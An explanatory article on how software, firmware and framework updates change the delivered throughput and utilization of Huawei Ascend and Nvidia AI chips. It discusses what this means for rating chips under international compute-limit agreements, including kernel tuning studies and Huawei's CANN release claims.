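# How software updates change the delivered-throughput ratings of AI chips already in use

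## What a delivered-throughput rating measures and why software can change it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, chiefly multiplying large matrices. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs) for this purpose, and the Chinese company Huawei makes a competing line of neural processing units (NPUs) called Ascend. An accelerator's hardware sets the maximum number of operations it can perform per second. In practice it usually does far less useful work than that, and how much it does depends on its software as well as its hardware. A software update can therefore make an accelerator faster even after it has been in use for years.

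Software updates that raise a chip's throughput complicate any agreement that limits or trades computing power between states with different chips. Suppose that the United States and China each accept a cap on computing power, and their negotiators count one Ascend chip as one fifth of an Nvidia H100 because it does a fifth as much work in tests at the time. A year later, Huawei releases new software, and the installed Ascend chips do 50% more work. By the negotiators' measure, each Ascend is now worth three tenths of an H100, so China has more computing power without having added any chips. The parties can keep counting each Ascend as one fifth or revise the fraction, and the choice affects how many chips each side may hold.

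As of November 2026, no agreement in force appears to contain such a fraction. After their September summit, Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, but the experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive governance. In November, the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding.

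*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, describes thresholds that negotiators could state in total operations, in operations per second, or in "total processing performance", a unit from US export controls that is derived from a chip's specification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would limit training and track chips, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. Rating chips by delivered work is therefore an option that negotiators might choose, but it has no track record.

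### Peak throughput, delivered throughput and utilization

Peak throughput is the most operations per second that the hardware could perform, as given in its specification. Manufacturers calculate it by multiplying the operations each core can do in one clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, reconstructed the calculation for one model in Huawei's Ascend 910B series: 8,704 operations per cycle per core, times 20 cores, times 1.8 billion cycles per second, gives about 313 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s). The best 910B has a peak throughput of 400 TFLOP/s and the H100 about 990, both in 16-bit arithmetic. The calculation uses the chip's highest clock speed, and AMD warns in *System Speed-of-Light*, a documentation page for its performance profiler, that maximums calculated this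 way may not be realistic for every workload.

Delivered throughput is the useful work a chip does per second on a stated workload with stated software. For language models, the natural unit is the token, a word or fragment of a word. Utilization is delivered throughput divided by peak throughput, and calculating it requires converting tokens into operations.

The usual conversion is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, which Google researchers introduced with their PaLM language model in 2022 and which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adopted for its own measurements. In its general form:

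MFU = (tokens per second × operations the model requires per token) / peak operations per second

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts two operations per parameter in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition, and about four in the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the model. Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in its text, adds a further 12 × layers × model width × sequence length operations per token.

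The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a steady-state MFU of 21%, measured against a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per GPU, so each GPU did about 470 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, so training on one token takes about 140 billion operations. This implies that each GPU processed around 3,400 tokens per second.

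MFU counts only the calculations that the model requires. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. This repeated work keeps the chip busy, but MFU does not count it because it doesn't advance the training. Conventions differ on which operations to include. Reflection leaves out the attention operations, which made up about 2% of the total in its main training phase. In later training, it reports a median MFU of 13.7% on sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on sequences of 512,000. Attention takes more computation as sequences get longer, so some of that fall is probably due to the omitted operations rather than lost efficiency.

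### How software changes utilization

A software stack lies between the model and the chip. At the top is a framework such as PyTorch, in which developers define the model. Extensions like Megatron divide the work among thousands of chips. A compiler turns the model into a sequence of operations and merges some of them, which reduces memory reads and writes. Each operation (Huawei calls it an operator) runs on the chip as a kernel, a small program for one task such as matrix multiplication. A communication library moves data between chips, and at the bottom a driver passes the work to the hardware. Huawei's stack for its Ascend chips, CANN, is the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA.

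Every layer can leave the chip idle. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, explains that the matrix unit in an Ascend core accepts two 16-by-16 matrices at a time. A matrix 17 columns wide would need two blocks, and the hardware would spend a full cycle on the second even though it was almost empty. The team therefore made its model's dimensions multiples of 256, which still divide evenly into 16-wide blocks after the framework has spread the work over many chips.

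Reflection's engineers found that one of their kernels, for a minor normalization step, occupied so many of the GPU's processing units that the communication library had no room to run, which left the GPUs waiting for each other's data. Replacing the kernel cut the time per training step by 10%, which means about 11% more tokens per second from the same GPUs. The engineers also found that Python, the framework's language, was pausing to free unused memory at different times on different machines, and each pause held up the other machines. They made all the machines do this together every 50 steps.

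The Pangu team reports that it raised MFU on Ascend chips from 18.9% to 30.0% by combining several changes of this sort. It reworked how its software split the model, exchanged data and managed memory.

Utilization also depends on the cluster around the chip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the overhead of one common kind of communication at 10 to 15% with 64 GPUs, and says that a scheduler can slow a job by a factor of two or three by scattering it at random over a 512-GPU cluster. A chip tested alone would get quite a different rating from the same chip in a large cluster.

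### The conversion ratio

A rating is the delivered throughput that the parties to an agreement assign to a type of chip. The conversion ratio is one chip's rating divided by another's. For a Huawei chip H and an Nvidia chip N at time t:

r(t) = (P_H × u_H(t)) / (P_N × u_N(t))

P is peak throughput and u is utilization. Only u depends on time, t, because the hardware fixes P when the chip is made, while u keeps changing for as long as people work on the software.

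The best Ascend 910B is specified at 400 TFLOP/s and the H100 at 990. If, for illustration, utilization is 20% on the Ascend and 40% on the H100, the Ascend delivers 80 TFLOP/s and the H100 396, a ratio of 0.20. If Huawei's software then raises the Ascend's utilization to 30%, the ratio becomes 0.30, and a stock of 10,000 Ascend chips goes from about 2,000 H100 equivalents to about 3,000.

If Nvidia's software also improves by half over the same period, from 40% to 60%, the ratio returns to 0.20, because equal proportional gains cancel. Equal gains in percentage points would still change the ratio. If each side gained ten points, the Ascend would go from 20% to 30% and the H100 from 40% to 50%, and the ratio would rise to 0.24. Conversion therefore depends on whether one stack improves proportionally faster than the other, and a large gain on Ascend is a poor guide to the ratio unless the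 gain on Nvidia's chips is also known.

Utilization cannot exceed 1, so improving it can in principle speed up a chip by a factor of at most 1/u, which is 5 for a chip at 20% and 2.5 for a chip at 40%. The practical ceiling is lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests aiming for an MFU above 40% in training, a target few would set if 80% were achievable. Still, the chip with the less mature software has more to gain, and this is the main reason to expect the ratio to drift in Huawei's favor. Nvidia's new chips can also start at low utilization, which weakens that expectation. Beam's 21% came from an expert team using a recent Nvidia generation, although Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks and needs a lot of communication between chips.

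The peak figure P also depends on which operations the manufacturer counts. Huawei's specifications show a rise from 320 TFLOP/s for the original Ascend 910 to 400 for the 910B. CSET attributes 40 of the extra 80 to a faster clock and 20 to an additional vector unit in each core. The last 20 came from counting vector operations that Huawei had left out for the older chip. If a manufacturer restates its peak upward and the chip does the same work as before, measured utilization u falls in proportion, so the delivered-throughput rating P × u stays the same, while a rating based on peak alone would rise.

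### Three kinds of speed-up

Software can raise tokens per second by keeping the chip busier with the same arithmetic, by doing the arithmetic at lower numerical precision, or by doing less of it. Which method it uses matters a good deal for a rating, though a buyer of computing time may not care. MFU, properly counted, distinguishes the first method, higher utilization, from the other two. The table gives figures for an imaginary chip with a peak of 400 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 800 in 8-bit, training a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token.

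| Change | Tokens per second | Operations required per token | Peak at the precision used | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1,000 | 120 billion | 400 TFLOP/s | 30% |
| Better kernels, same arithmetic | 1,500 | 120 billion | 400 TFLOP/s | 45% |
| 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit | 1,500 | 120 billion | 800 TFLOP/s | 22.5% |
| Model with a third fewer active parameters | 1,500 | 80 billion | 400 TFLOP/s | 30% |

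Each change raises the chip's token throughput by 50%, but only better kernels raise its model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's peak compute rate while output rises by only half, so MFU falls. With the smaller model, MFU stays the same because the reduction in computation per token exactly offsets the extra tokens.

The condition "properly counted" matters because papers divide by different peaks. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) divides by the peak for whatever precision the software used, as the table does. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, always divides by the peak for BF16, a 16-bit format. By that rule, the 8-bit row would show 45%, and the increase would look the same as one from better kernels. With enough low-precision arithmetic, the figure could exceed 100%.

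Skipping arithmetic causes a similar problem. Some accelerators can skip zeros in a matrix if the zeros follow a set pattern, and vendors often publish a peak that counts the skipped operations. In its comparison with Nvidia's H200, AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* halves such figures to recover the ordinary "dense" peak. Skipped operations are harder to see in mixture-of-experts models. Training software can cap the number of tokens each sub-network processes and have the surplus skip the layer, which evens out the load and speeds up the run. Multiplying tokens per second by the standard number of operations per token then overstates the arithmetic the chips did. In the Pangu team's tests, this method dropped about 6% of tokens in a model of 20 billion parameters and about 8% in one of 718 billion. The smaller model also learned measurably less well, so the team abandoned the method.

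The parties to an agreement could exclude the effects of precision and reduced arithmetic by fixing the model and the number format in the test workload. The rating would then change only with utilization. The test would be somewhat less realistic, because a developer who can train in 8-bit without harming the model gets more out of the chip than a 16-bit test would show.

### Default, typical and expert throughput

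Even with the model and precision fixed, a chip's delivered throughput depends on who runs the test, because people tune the software to different degrees. A default recipe is the software as the vendor ships it, with standard settings. Typical users tune it a little. The best experts rework much of the stack. Reflection, for example, developed its own training framework from Megatron, built its own job scheduler, and combined them with open-source kernels. A rating has to be based on one of these levels of tuning.

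The same chip can deliver very different throughput depending on the software it runs. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) compares two ways of running an audio model called Bagpiper on a single H100. A plain PyTorch program that worked in sequence produced 52.7 tokens per second, at an MFU of 0.096%. Serving software that handled many streams at once produced 5,694.5 tokens per second, 108 times as many, at an MFU of 9.95%. This is an extreme case, since no commercial service would choose the slow version, but it shows that a throughput figure for an H100 means little unless the software is stated.

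AMD's MI300X guide (2026) is a fair indication of the effort ordinary tuning takes. It covers automatic tuning and optimizing kernels by hand, and AMD estimates that reading it alone takes 48 minutes.

AMD has also begun to publish more than one figure for a chip. Its engineer Ben Sander distinguishes peak FLOPs from "max-achievable FLOPs", the highest sustained throughput found in a search over many matrix sizes, and from "typical attained FLOPs", an average over a representative set of matrix multiplications that the testers fix in advance. The summaries in *Posts by Ben Sander* date the typical figure to October 2026. The max-achievable figure resembles an expert's rating and the typical one a typical user's, but both cover only matrix multiplication, so a chip would still score well even if it had to wait for other chips in a cluster.

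Expert and default ratings also differ in timing. Experts tend to find an improvement first, and the vendor may add it to the standard release months later. The default rating would rise only then, even though the most capable laboratories were already using the improvement. An expert rating would rise immediately but would overstate what most owners of the chip can do.

The rating also depends on the period measured. Beam's 21% describes steady running. The average over all executed steps was 18%, which includes the slower steps after each of the run's 103 recoveries from a fault, when throughput took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its plateau. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that Reflection kept; the rest went to failures, restarts, lost progress and other uses of the cluster. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of peak over the whole run. One team with one type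 of chip could thus honestly report 21%, 18% or 14%, so the parties would have to write down which they mean.

### Frozen ratings and periodic re-rating

The parties set a frozen rating when they sign the agreement and keep it unchanged until the agreement ends. If an Ascend chip counts as one fifth of an H100 at signing, it counts as one fifth throughout, whatever software either side installs.

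Under periodic re-rating, the parties measure each type of chip again at set intervals and update its rating. The same Ascend chip counts as one fifth of an H100 until the next measurement, and then as whatever fraction that measurement gives.

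## Training large models on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C

The choice between frozen ratings and periodic re-rating matters only if software changes delivered throughput substantially. Several teams training language models on Huawei's Ascend 910B and its successor, the 910C, tuned their software and raised each chip's throughput to between about 1.2 and 3 times its starting level. Most of them compared a standard training setup with an expert-tuned one, rather than successive software releases. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much software can improve throughput than of how quickly the chips' owners will see that improvement.

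Each core of an Ascend chip has a matrix unit and a vector unit, which does simpler arithmetic on rows of numbers. A separate engine moves data between the chip's main memory and the small, fast memories inside the core, as *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains. The matrix unit provides most of the chip's peak throughput, so MFU is high only when software keeps that unit supplied with data.

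### Tuning Pangu Ultra MoE

The Pangu team raised MFU from 18.9% to 30.0% on a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of which are used for each token. The two figures come from clusters of different sizes. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE*, about 4,000 chips processed 0.61 million tokens per second with the starting software, and about 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million with the tuned software. Total throughput rose by a factor of 2.4, partly because of the extra chips. Throughput per chip rose by a factor of 1.6, from about 150 tokens per second to about 240.

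MFU rose by nearly the same factor, 1.59. The two measures should agree if the team counted the same operations per token and used the same peak in both runs, so the match is some evidence that utilization improved. The move to a larger cluster probably reduced the measured gain a little, because chips usually spend more time communicating as their number grows.

The published MFU of 30.0% is harder to check. By the rule of six operations per parameter, training on one token takes about 234 billion operations, so 240 tokens per second is about 57 TFLOP/s. The team designed the model for the 910B, and 57 TFLOP/s is 14% of the 400 TFLOP/s peak of the chip's best version and 18% of the 313 TFLOP/s that CSET calculated for a slower version. The team must have counted many more operations, probably for attention, or divided by a lower peak. Either choice would leave the factor of 1.6 unchanged,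 but negotiators who multiplied the published MFU by the specified peak would credit the chip with 120 TFLOP/s, when the simpler count gives 57. Rating the chip in tokens per second on a fixed model avoids this problem.

The team made its changes in four steps and reports cumulative MFU gains of 15.8%, 28.6%, 49.2% and 58.7%. Dividing the MFU after each step by the MFU before it gives that step's contribution.

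| Change | How it saves time | Gain over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Selective recomputation and swapping | Recalculates only some intermediate results and parks others in the host computer's memory | 16% |
| Overlapped communication | Moves data for one batch while the chip computes on another | 11% |
| Host optimization | Lets the host's ordinary processors (CPUs) issue tasks early enough to keep the chips busy | 16% |
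| Fused kernels | Merges several small operations into one | 6% |

Each change's contribution would probably differ if the changes were made in another order, since each one affects how much the next can save. The paper also reports the whole series as results from the 6,000-chip cluster, although its introduction gives the 18.9% baseline for 4,000 chips. Even so, faster kernels clearly account for only a small part of the improvement, so a test that timed kernels one by one would have missed most of it.

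### Where the time in a training step goes

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports a larger increase in MFU, from 11.67% to 34.22%, or 2.93 times. The team continued training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used a CloudMatrix384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips through a fast network. The team started with an open-source training recipe, then changed the way it split the model among the chips, the division of work between the chips and the host CPUs, and the kernels.

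The team divides the time of one training step into four parts:

T_step = T_comp + T_comm + T_bubble + T_idle

T_comp is the time the chips spend on the model's computation. T_comm is the time spent on exposed communication, which is data exchange that does not overlap with computation. T_bubble is the time that chips holding one section of the model spend waiting for chips holding another. T_idle covers other stalls, such as those caused by an uneven workload or a late instruction from the host.

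MFU is inversely proportional to T_step as long as the model and batch stay the same. If a step takes 100 seconds at 11.67% MFU, its arithmetic would take 11.67 seconds at the chip's peak speed, and the rest is lost time. At 34.22% MFU, the same step takes about 34 seconds, so the team had to cut the step time by about two thirds.

Communication was the largest target, taking up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels in the team's profile. If kernel time is a fair guide to elapsed time, removing all communication would have made the training step only about 2.1 times as fast, so the team must also have sped up the computation or cut the waits to reach 2.93 times.

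Almost half of the communication time went to combining partial results. When a model is too large for one chip's memory, the software can split each matrix across several chips and add up their results. Each 910C processor has 64 GB of memory, and with a simple recipe, the matrices have to be split four ways to fit. The team split them only two ways in the attention layers and left the experts (the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model) whole. The chips then had fewer results to exchange, and each multiplied larger matrices, which suits the matrix unit.

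Bubbles come from pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its output to the next group. At the beginning and end of a step, some groups sit idle. The usual remedy is to give each group several short runs of layers from different depths of the model instead of one long run, so that work reaches every group sooner. The Pangu team used this method to cut the bubble from 18.98% to 10.49%. If those percentages are shares of the whole step, the change alone would raise throughput by about 10%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at China Telecom and Huawei trained models of up to about 1.1 trillion parameters on Ascend clusters. In *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, they report a gain of about 10% from combining a similar schedule with overlapped communication.

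The Shenzhen team decided against DualPipeV, a schedule that overlaps the traffic between experts with computation. That traffic made up only 14.5% of communication time on the CloudMatrix384, whose network is fast. The schedule would also have needed memory for two sections of the model on each chip, and memory use had already reached 52 to 55 GB out of 64. A test that simply ports an Nvidia recipe to Ascend would probably underrate the Ascend chips, because a method that works well on one cluster can be a poor choice on another.

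Uneven work among experts is a common cause of idle time, because when many tokens go to experts on one chip, the other chips have to wait for it. The Pangu team wrote software that forecasts the load and moves experts between chips to balance it, and reports that this raised MFU by 10% in relative terms. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a later model from the team that instead divides 64 experts into eight groups, each normally on its own chip. For each token, the model must choose exactly one expert from every group, so all the chips get the same amount of work. In the team's simulation of ordinary routing with 16 tokens and eight chips, the load was almost never even.

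An agreement would have to treat these two remedies differently. Software that moves experts around speeds up an existing model on existing chips, so re-rating the chips on a fixed model would show the gain. The grouped design changes the model, so a rating based on an older test model would leave out the gain, even though the owner gets more useful work from the chips.

Memory affects every term in the equation. The optimizer, the software that adjusts the model after each step, keeps three 32-bit numbers for every parameter. The Shenzhen team stored these in the host computer's memory and brought them to the chip in portions, fetching the next while the chip worked on the current one. This freed chip memory for larger batches, which shrink the bubble, and for more intermediate results, which the chip then does not have to recalculate.

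### Kernels that leave the matrix unit idle

In the Shenzhen team's profile, ordinary matrix multiplication already ran well. Its two main kernels kept the matrix unit in use 85% and 95% of the time, so better software could gain little there. The kernel that took the most computing time, 17%, handled the backward pass of DeepSeek's sparse attention. While it ran, the matrix unit was multiplying only about a tenth of the time.

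Standard attention relates each token to all the earlier ones, and the software can arrange this work in large regular blocks. Sparse attention selects a limited number of relevant entries and ignores the rest. This takes much less arithmetic, but the selected entries are scattered through memory. The core has to calculate their addresses, gather them and, in the backward pass, write gradients back to the same scattered places. The kernel spends most of its time moving data while the matrix unit sits idle. Sparse attention can therefore lower MFU and still raise the number of tokens per second, because it removes arithmetic that the chip did efficiently.

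The team found that the entries selected for neighboring tokens overlapped by 99.8%, yet the original kernel fetched them again for every token. The new kernel processes several neighboring tokens together and reads the shared data once, which made the backward pass up to 1.24 times as fast. Since the kernel took 17% of computing time, this saves only about 3% of the total.

The profile also shows 206,503 kernel launches in one step, 58% of which finished in under 20 microseconds. More than 40,000 only converted numbers from one format to another. Many of these small operations read their input from main memory, change it slightly and write it back for the next operation to read again. A fused kernel keeps the intermediate values inside the core until it has finished the whole sequence.

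One such sequence computes an activation function, a simple nonlinear operation between matrix multiplications. Fusing its forward pass cut the time from 1.48 seconds to 0.17. The team rewrote seven groups of operations this way, cutting their combined time from 10.2 seconds to 3.5. This saved nearly 17% of the step's computation time of about 40 seconds, five times as much as improving the sparse-attention pass, even though that pass was the largest single item in the profile.

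Part of this gain came from lower precision. The original software converted some data from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers before moving it, which doubled the amount to move. The new kernels move 16-bit numbers and convert them inside the core, where they still do the sensitive sums in 32 bits. The model trains in mixed precision before and after the change, so a test rule that specified only "16-bit training" would allow the change. Parties that wanted to keep precision out of the rating would have to state the format at each stage, or accept any format that trains the model equally well.

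### A firmware change and the effect of scale

A case in Liu and colleagues' report comes closest to a software update for chips already in use. Ascend chips save power by lowering their clock speed when they appear to be idle, based on how long operations take. The TeleChat3 models use many very short operations to send tokens to experts and collect the results. These triggered the power-saving mode during training and slowed the chips. The team changed the threshold in the firmware, the software built into the device, and throughput rose by 25 to 30% in jobs on 4,096 chips.

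The fix changed neither the hardware nor the model's arithmetic. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, it would have raised a chip's rating from one fifth of an H100 to about a quarter. But the gain depends on the workload. A model with longer operations would not have triggered the power-saving mode, so it would have gained nothing from the fix. Outside owners may also need Huawei's help to make such a change, since manufacturers usually control the firmware.

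Other fixes in the report helped large clusters much more than small ones. Monitoring programs and other processes on the host computers were competing with the training job for CPU time. Reserving some CPU cores for training raised average throughput by 1 to 2% in small experiments and by 10 to 15% in large configurations. In a synchronized job, every chip waits for the slowest one, so an occasional delay on one machine holds up more chips as the cluster grows. A change in how the hosts managed memory added another 3 to 5% on 4,096 chips. An inspector who re-rated Ascend chips on a few machines would have missed most of the gain from reserving CPU cores.

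### Kernels and frameworks written by AI agents

Engineers used to make nearly all of these improvements by hand. The Shenzhen team used AuraKernel for some of this work. AuraKernel is an AI agent that rewrites kernels in AscendC, Huawei's kernel programming language, or in a version of Triton, a more general language.

AuraKernel starts from a kernel that already gives correct results. A mathematical solver first chooses how to cut the data into tiles small enough for the core's fast memories. Since loading, multiplying and storing can take place at the same time on different tiles, the slowest of these stages sets the pace. The solver therefore looks for the tiling p that makes the slowest stage as short as possible:

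minimize over p: max {T_load(p), T_multiply(p), T_store(p), T_control(p)}

The team's version has two loading stages. On ordinary matrix multiplication, better tiling alone cut the running time by 6.55%. A language model then proposes changes to the code. The system compiles each version, checks its results and times it on a real chip. It keeps a version only if it is at least 2% faster than the best so far. When an approach fails, the agent goes back to an earlier version and tries another. It also stores successful changes for use on other kernels. The agent may not move work out of the timed section, because that would make a kernel look faster without saving any time.

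The agent sped up 14 small operators by an average of 2.06 times and a maximum of 11.9 times. It also produced the faster sparse-attention kernel. How much the whole run gains depends on how much time each operator originally took, which is why the sparse-attention kernel improved it by only 3%.

In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the larger task of writing a complete training framework for one model on one type of chip. General frameworks such as Megatron contain code for many models and machines, and settings that suit them all are rarely the best for any one. The agent must first reproduce the existing framework's results bit for bit. It may then rearrange the calculations as long as the model trains equally well. Test scripts that the agent cannot edit measure speed and training quality after each change.

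The study used the same one-billion-parameter model, MiniCPM5-1B, on two Nvidia H100s and two Ascend 910 chips. The agent's framework raised MFU from 48.5% to 50.8% on the H100s and from 40.2% to 46.4% on the Ascend chips. Ascend's MFU thus rose from 83% of the H100's to 91%. With peak throughput unchanged, the conversion ratio would rise by about 10%, for instance from 0.20 to 0.22.

That is evidence that agents can narrow the gap between software stacks while speeding up both, and it fits the expectation that less mature software has more to gain. The agents overtook the existing framework after roughly 3 to 5 accepted rounds of changes on Ascend, compared with 12 to 20 on the H100, which suggests that Huawei's MindSpeed framework had more easy improvements left than Megatron.

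Other results in the study complicate the comparison. A mixture-of-experts model gained 17.7% on the H100, slightly more than MiniCPM5-1B gained on Ascend. The largest gain, 33.2%, was on Ascend, but it came from a very small model, and the baseline was plain PyTorch instead of MindSpeed. The choice of agent may also matter. In a separate test on the same small model, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 wrote a framework that reached 24.9% MFU, compared with 30.6% in the main experiment. For MiniCPM5-1B, a framework written by an earlier Claude model reached 37.0% on 32 Ascend chips, compared with 33.6% for MindSpeed, a gain of 10% instead of 15%. One matched pair of two-chip tests is weak evidence for a forecast.

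Agents may also do better on Nvidia's chips, because language models learn to program from public code. *SLAI T-Rex* notes that far more public code exists for CUDA than for Ascend. AscendC kernels are also harder to write in one respect, because the programmer has to coordinate code on the host with code on the chip. AuraKernel compensates by learning from its own measurements. The paper cites other AscendC agents that rely on special training, a simplified programming language or repeated profiling. If these agents succeed, Ascend's shortage of experienced programmers will matter less.

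Agents also shorten the time between improvements. On the H100, the agent's framework for one small model overtook Megatron after about ten hours and reached its final speed two to three days later. Ordinary automation can also save time. Liu and colleagues used an optimization program to choose how to divide a 438-billion-parameter model among 4,096 chips. The program took half a day, compared with about seven days for experts, and its plan was 0.3% faster than their best. If chips are re-rated annually, improvements that take days to make could go uncounted for most of a year.

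### What the comparisons can support

The table collects the MFU figures from *Pangu Ultra MoE*, *SLAI T-Rex* and He and colleagues, with the software that each team started from.

| Model and chip | Starting software | Starting MFU | Tuned MFU | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Ascend 910B | The team's own baseline | 18.9% | 30.0% | 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Ascend 910C | Open-source recipe | 11.67% | 34.22% | 2.93 |
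| MiniCPM5-1B, Ascend 910 | MindSpeed | 40.2% | 46.4% | 1.15 |
| MiniCPM5-130M, Ascend 910 | PyTorch | 23.0% | 30.6% | 1.33 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, H100 | Megatron | 48.5% | 50.8% | 1.05 |

The chip, the model and the team all changed between the first two rows, so the rise from 30.0% in 2025 to 34.22% in 2026 does not by itself show a year of progress. The starting figures fell from 18.9% to 11.67%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a new kind of attention for which the available kernels were still slow. Utilization can therefore fall when developers adopt a new type of model and recover as programmers improve the software for it. If the parties kept one test model for the life of an agreement, they would probably see a steady rise, but if they switched to a current model at each re-rating, the measured throughput could fall even though the software had improved.

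The factors also depend heavily on the baseline. An open-source recipe is roughly what an ordinary owner would use, so the factor of 2.93 mostly measures the gap between default and expert tuning at one point in time. On this evidence, the choice between testing with default or expert tuning could change an Ascend chip's rating more than any single software update described here.

Gains also differ widely between models, so no single speedup could serve as a correction factor for Ascend chips in general. *Accelerating Model Training on Ascend Chips* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 135 cases from three years of work on Ascend systems. It describes Hermes, a tool that finds what is slowing a training job and recommends remedies. Hermes made training 3.05 times as fast for PanGu-α, an early Chinese language model, 1.91 times as fast for MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition model,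 and 1.19 times as fast for a mixture-of-experts model.

Most of the authors have some interest in good results for Ascend. Huawei employees wrote both Pangu papers and helped write the TeleChat3 report and the Hermes paper. The Shenzhen institute does not belong to Huawei, but it was presenting its own system on Huawei's hardware. He and colleagues, who come from Chinese universities and the AI company ModelBest, report results for both vendors, which gives them less reason to favor one. They were also testing their own product, but they have put their code and the resulting frameworks online, so others can check the figures. None of these studies repeats another's measurement, so each result rests on one team's account.

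The firmware change in the TeleChat3 report and the tests in *ForgeTrain* are the most useful comparisons for a rating because both keep the model and hardware the same. Neither compares versions of CANN. The *ForgeTrain* tests on Ascend ran on CANN 8.5.0, so their gains came from the framework above it. Measuring the effect of a new CANN release alone would require running the same model on the same chips under successive versions, with no other tuning between runs.

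## Huawei's CANN releases and DeepSeek's libraries for Ascend

Huawei publishes some before-and-after speed figures with new versions of CANN. These figures are the closest thing to a public record of how updates affect Ascend chips already in use, but Huawei makes the chips and gives few details of its tests. DeepSeek has also released software for Ascend, but wrote it mainly for Huawei's newer 950 series, so the software's results are weak evidence about the 910B and 910C.

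Huawei names product lines instead of chips in its release notes. Atlas A2 machines contain the 910B, according to the installation guide (*安装指南*) for Triton-Ascend, a kernel-programming tool. Another edition of the guide gives "910C" as another name for Atlas A3.

### CANN from version 8.5 onward

With version 8.5.0, Huawei opened CANN's source code for A2 and A3 machines, from the operators down to the drivers, and let owners upgrade some parts separately. Huawei's *Open Source Updates* describes these changes but gives no speed figures. A trial version of 9.0.0 followed on March 31, 2026, according to Huawei's *CHANGELOG* (2026).

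Huawei's main speed claims for installed chips are in its *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes*. The table sorts them by whether the speed-up comes from keeping the chip busier, using lower precision or doing less arithmetic.

| Change in 9.0.0 | Gain that Huawei claims | Kind of speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, backward pass (A2, A3) | Operator 2 to 6 times as fast or more; "model efficiency" up 1.5 times or more | Busier chip |
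| Standard attention, backward pass (A3) | About 10% on average over 8.5.0 | Busier chip |
| Repeatable communication between machines (A2) | 2 times as fast | Busier chip |
| Small transfers of stored attention data (A2) | More than 50% | Busier chip |
| Matrix multiplication with 4-bit numbers (A3) | None stated | Lower precision |
| Block-sparse attention (A2, A3) | Operator 5 times as fast with 90% of the computation skipped | Less arithmetic |

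The 10% figure is uncertain. Huawei's English text gives the gain as "more than 1% and 10% on average" and names two versions of the kernel, so one may have gained 1% and the other 10%.

Repeatable communication matters only to owners who need identical results from repeated runs. Even after the update, it can be almost 30% slower than ordinary communication. An inspector who insisted on exactly repeatable tests might therefore measure lower throughput than the owner gets in daily use.

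Updates can also change throughput without changing the speed of a normal step. Huawei lists a fix for a communication timeout that sometimes occurred more than 500 steps into a training job on about 4,000 chips. Timeouts like this usually force a restart, so the fix should let owners finish more training in a month, though the gain probably wouldn't show up in a one-hour benchmark. A fault in version 9.0.0 had the opposite effect, making recovery from a broken link take more than ten minutes instead of a few for some models.

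The highlights of Huawei's later CANN releases include less for the 910 series. Huawei's *C API* notes for version 9.1.0 list new functions for the 950PR and 950DT, the two variants of the 950. The key features of 9.2.0-beta.1 in Huawei's *CANN文档*, from August 2026, help owners find compatible versions and install drivers. If Huawei's engineers are now concentrating on the 950, the older chips may improve more slowly, although outsiders can keep working on the open code.

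### From a faster operator to a faster model

A model spends only part of its running time in any one operator, so making that operator faster speeds up the whole model by less. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the overall gain:

S = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

S is the speed-up of the whole model, s is the speed-up of the operator, and f is the share of the original running time that the operator took. The rest of the model still takes 1 − f of the original time, and the operator now takes f/s instead of f.

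Solving for f gives a way to check Huawei's claim for sparse attention:

f = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s)

Huawei's two figures are consistent if the model originally spent about 40 to 67% of its time on the backward pass of sparse attention and nothing else changed. If this operator became 6 times as fast and that made the whole model 1.5 times as fast, the operator originally took 40% of the time. In a training step of 100 seconds, it would have taken 40 seconds before the update and about 7 afterwards. If the operator became only twice as fast, it must have originally taken 67% of the time to produce the same overall gain.

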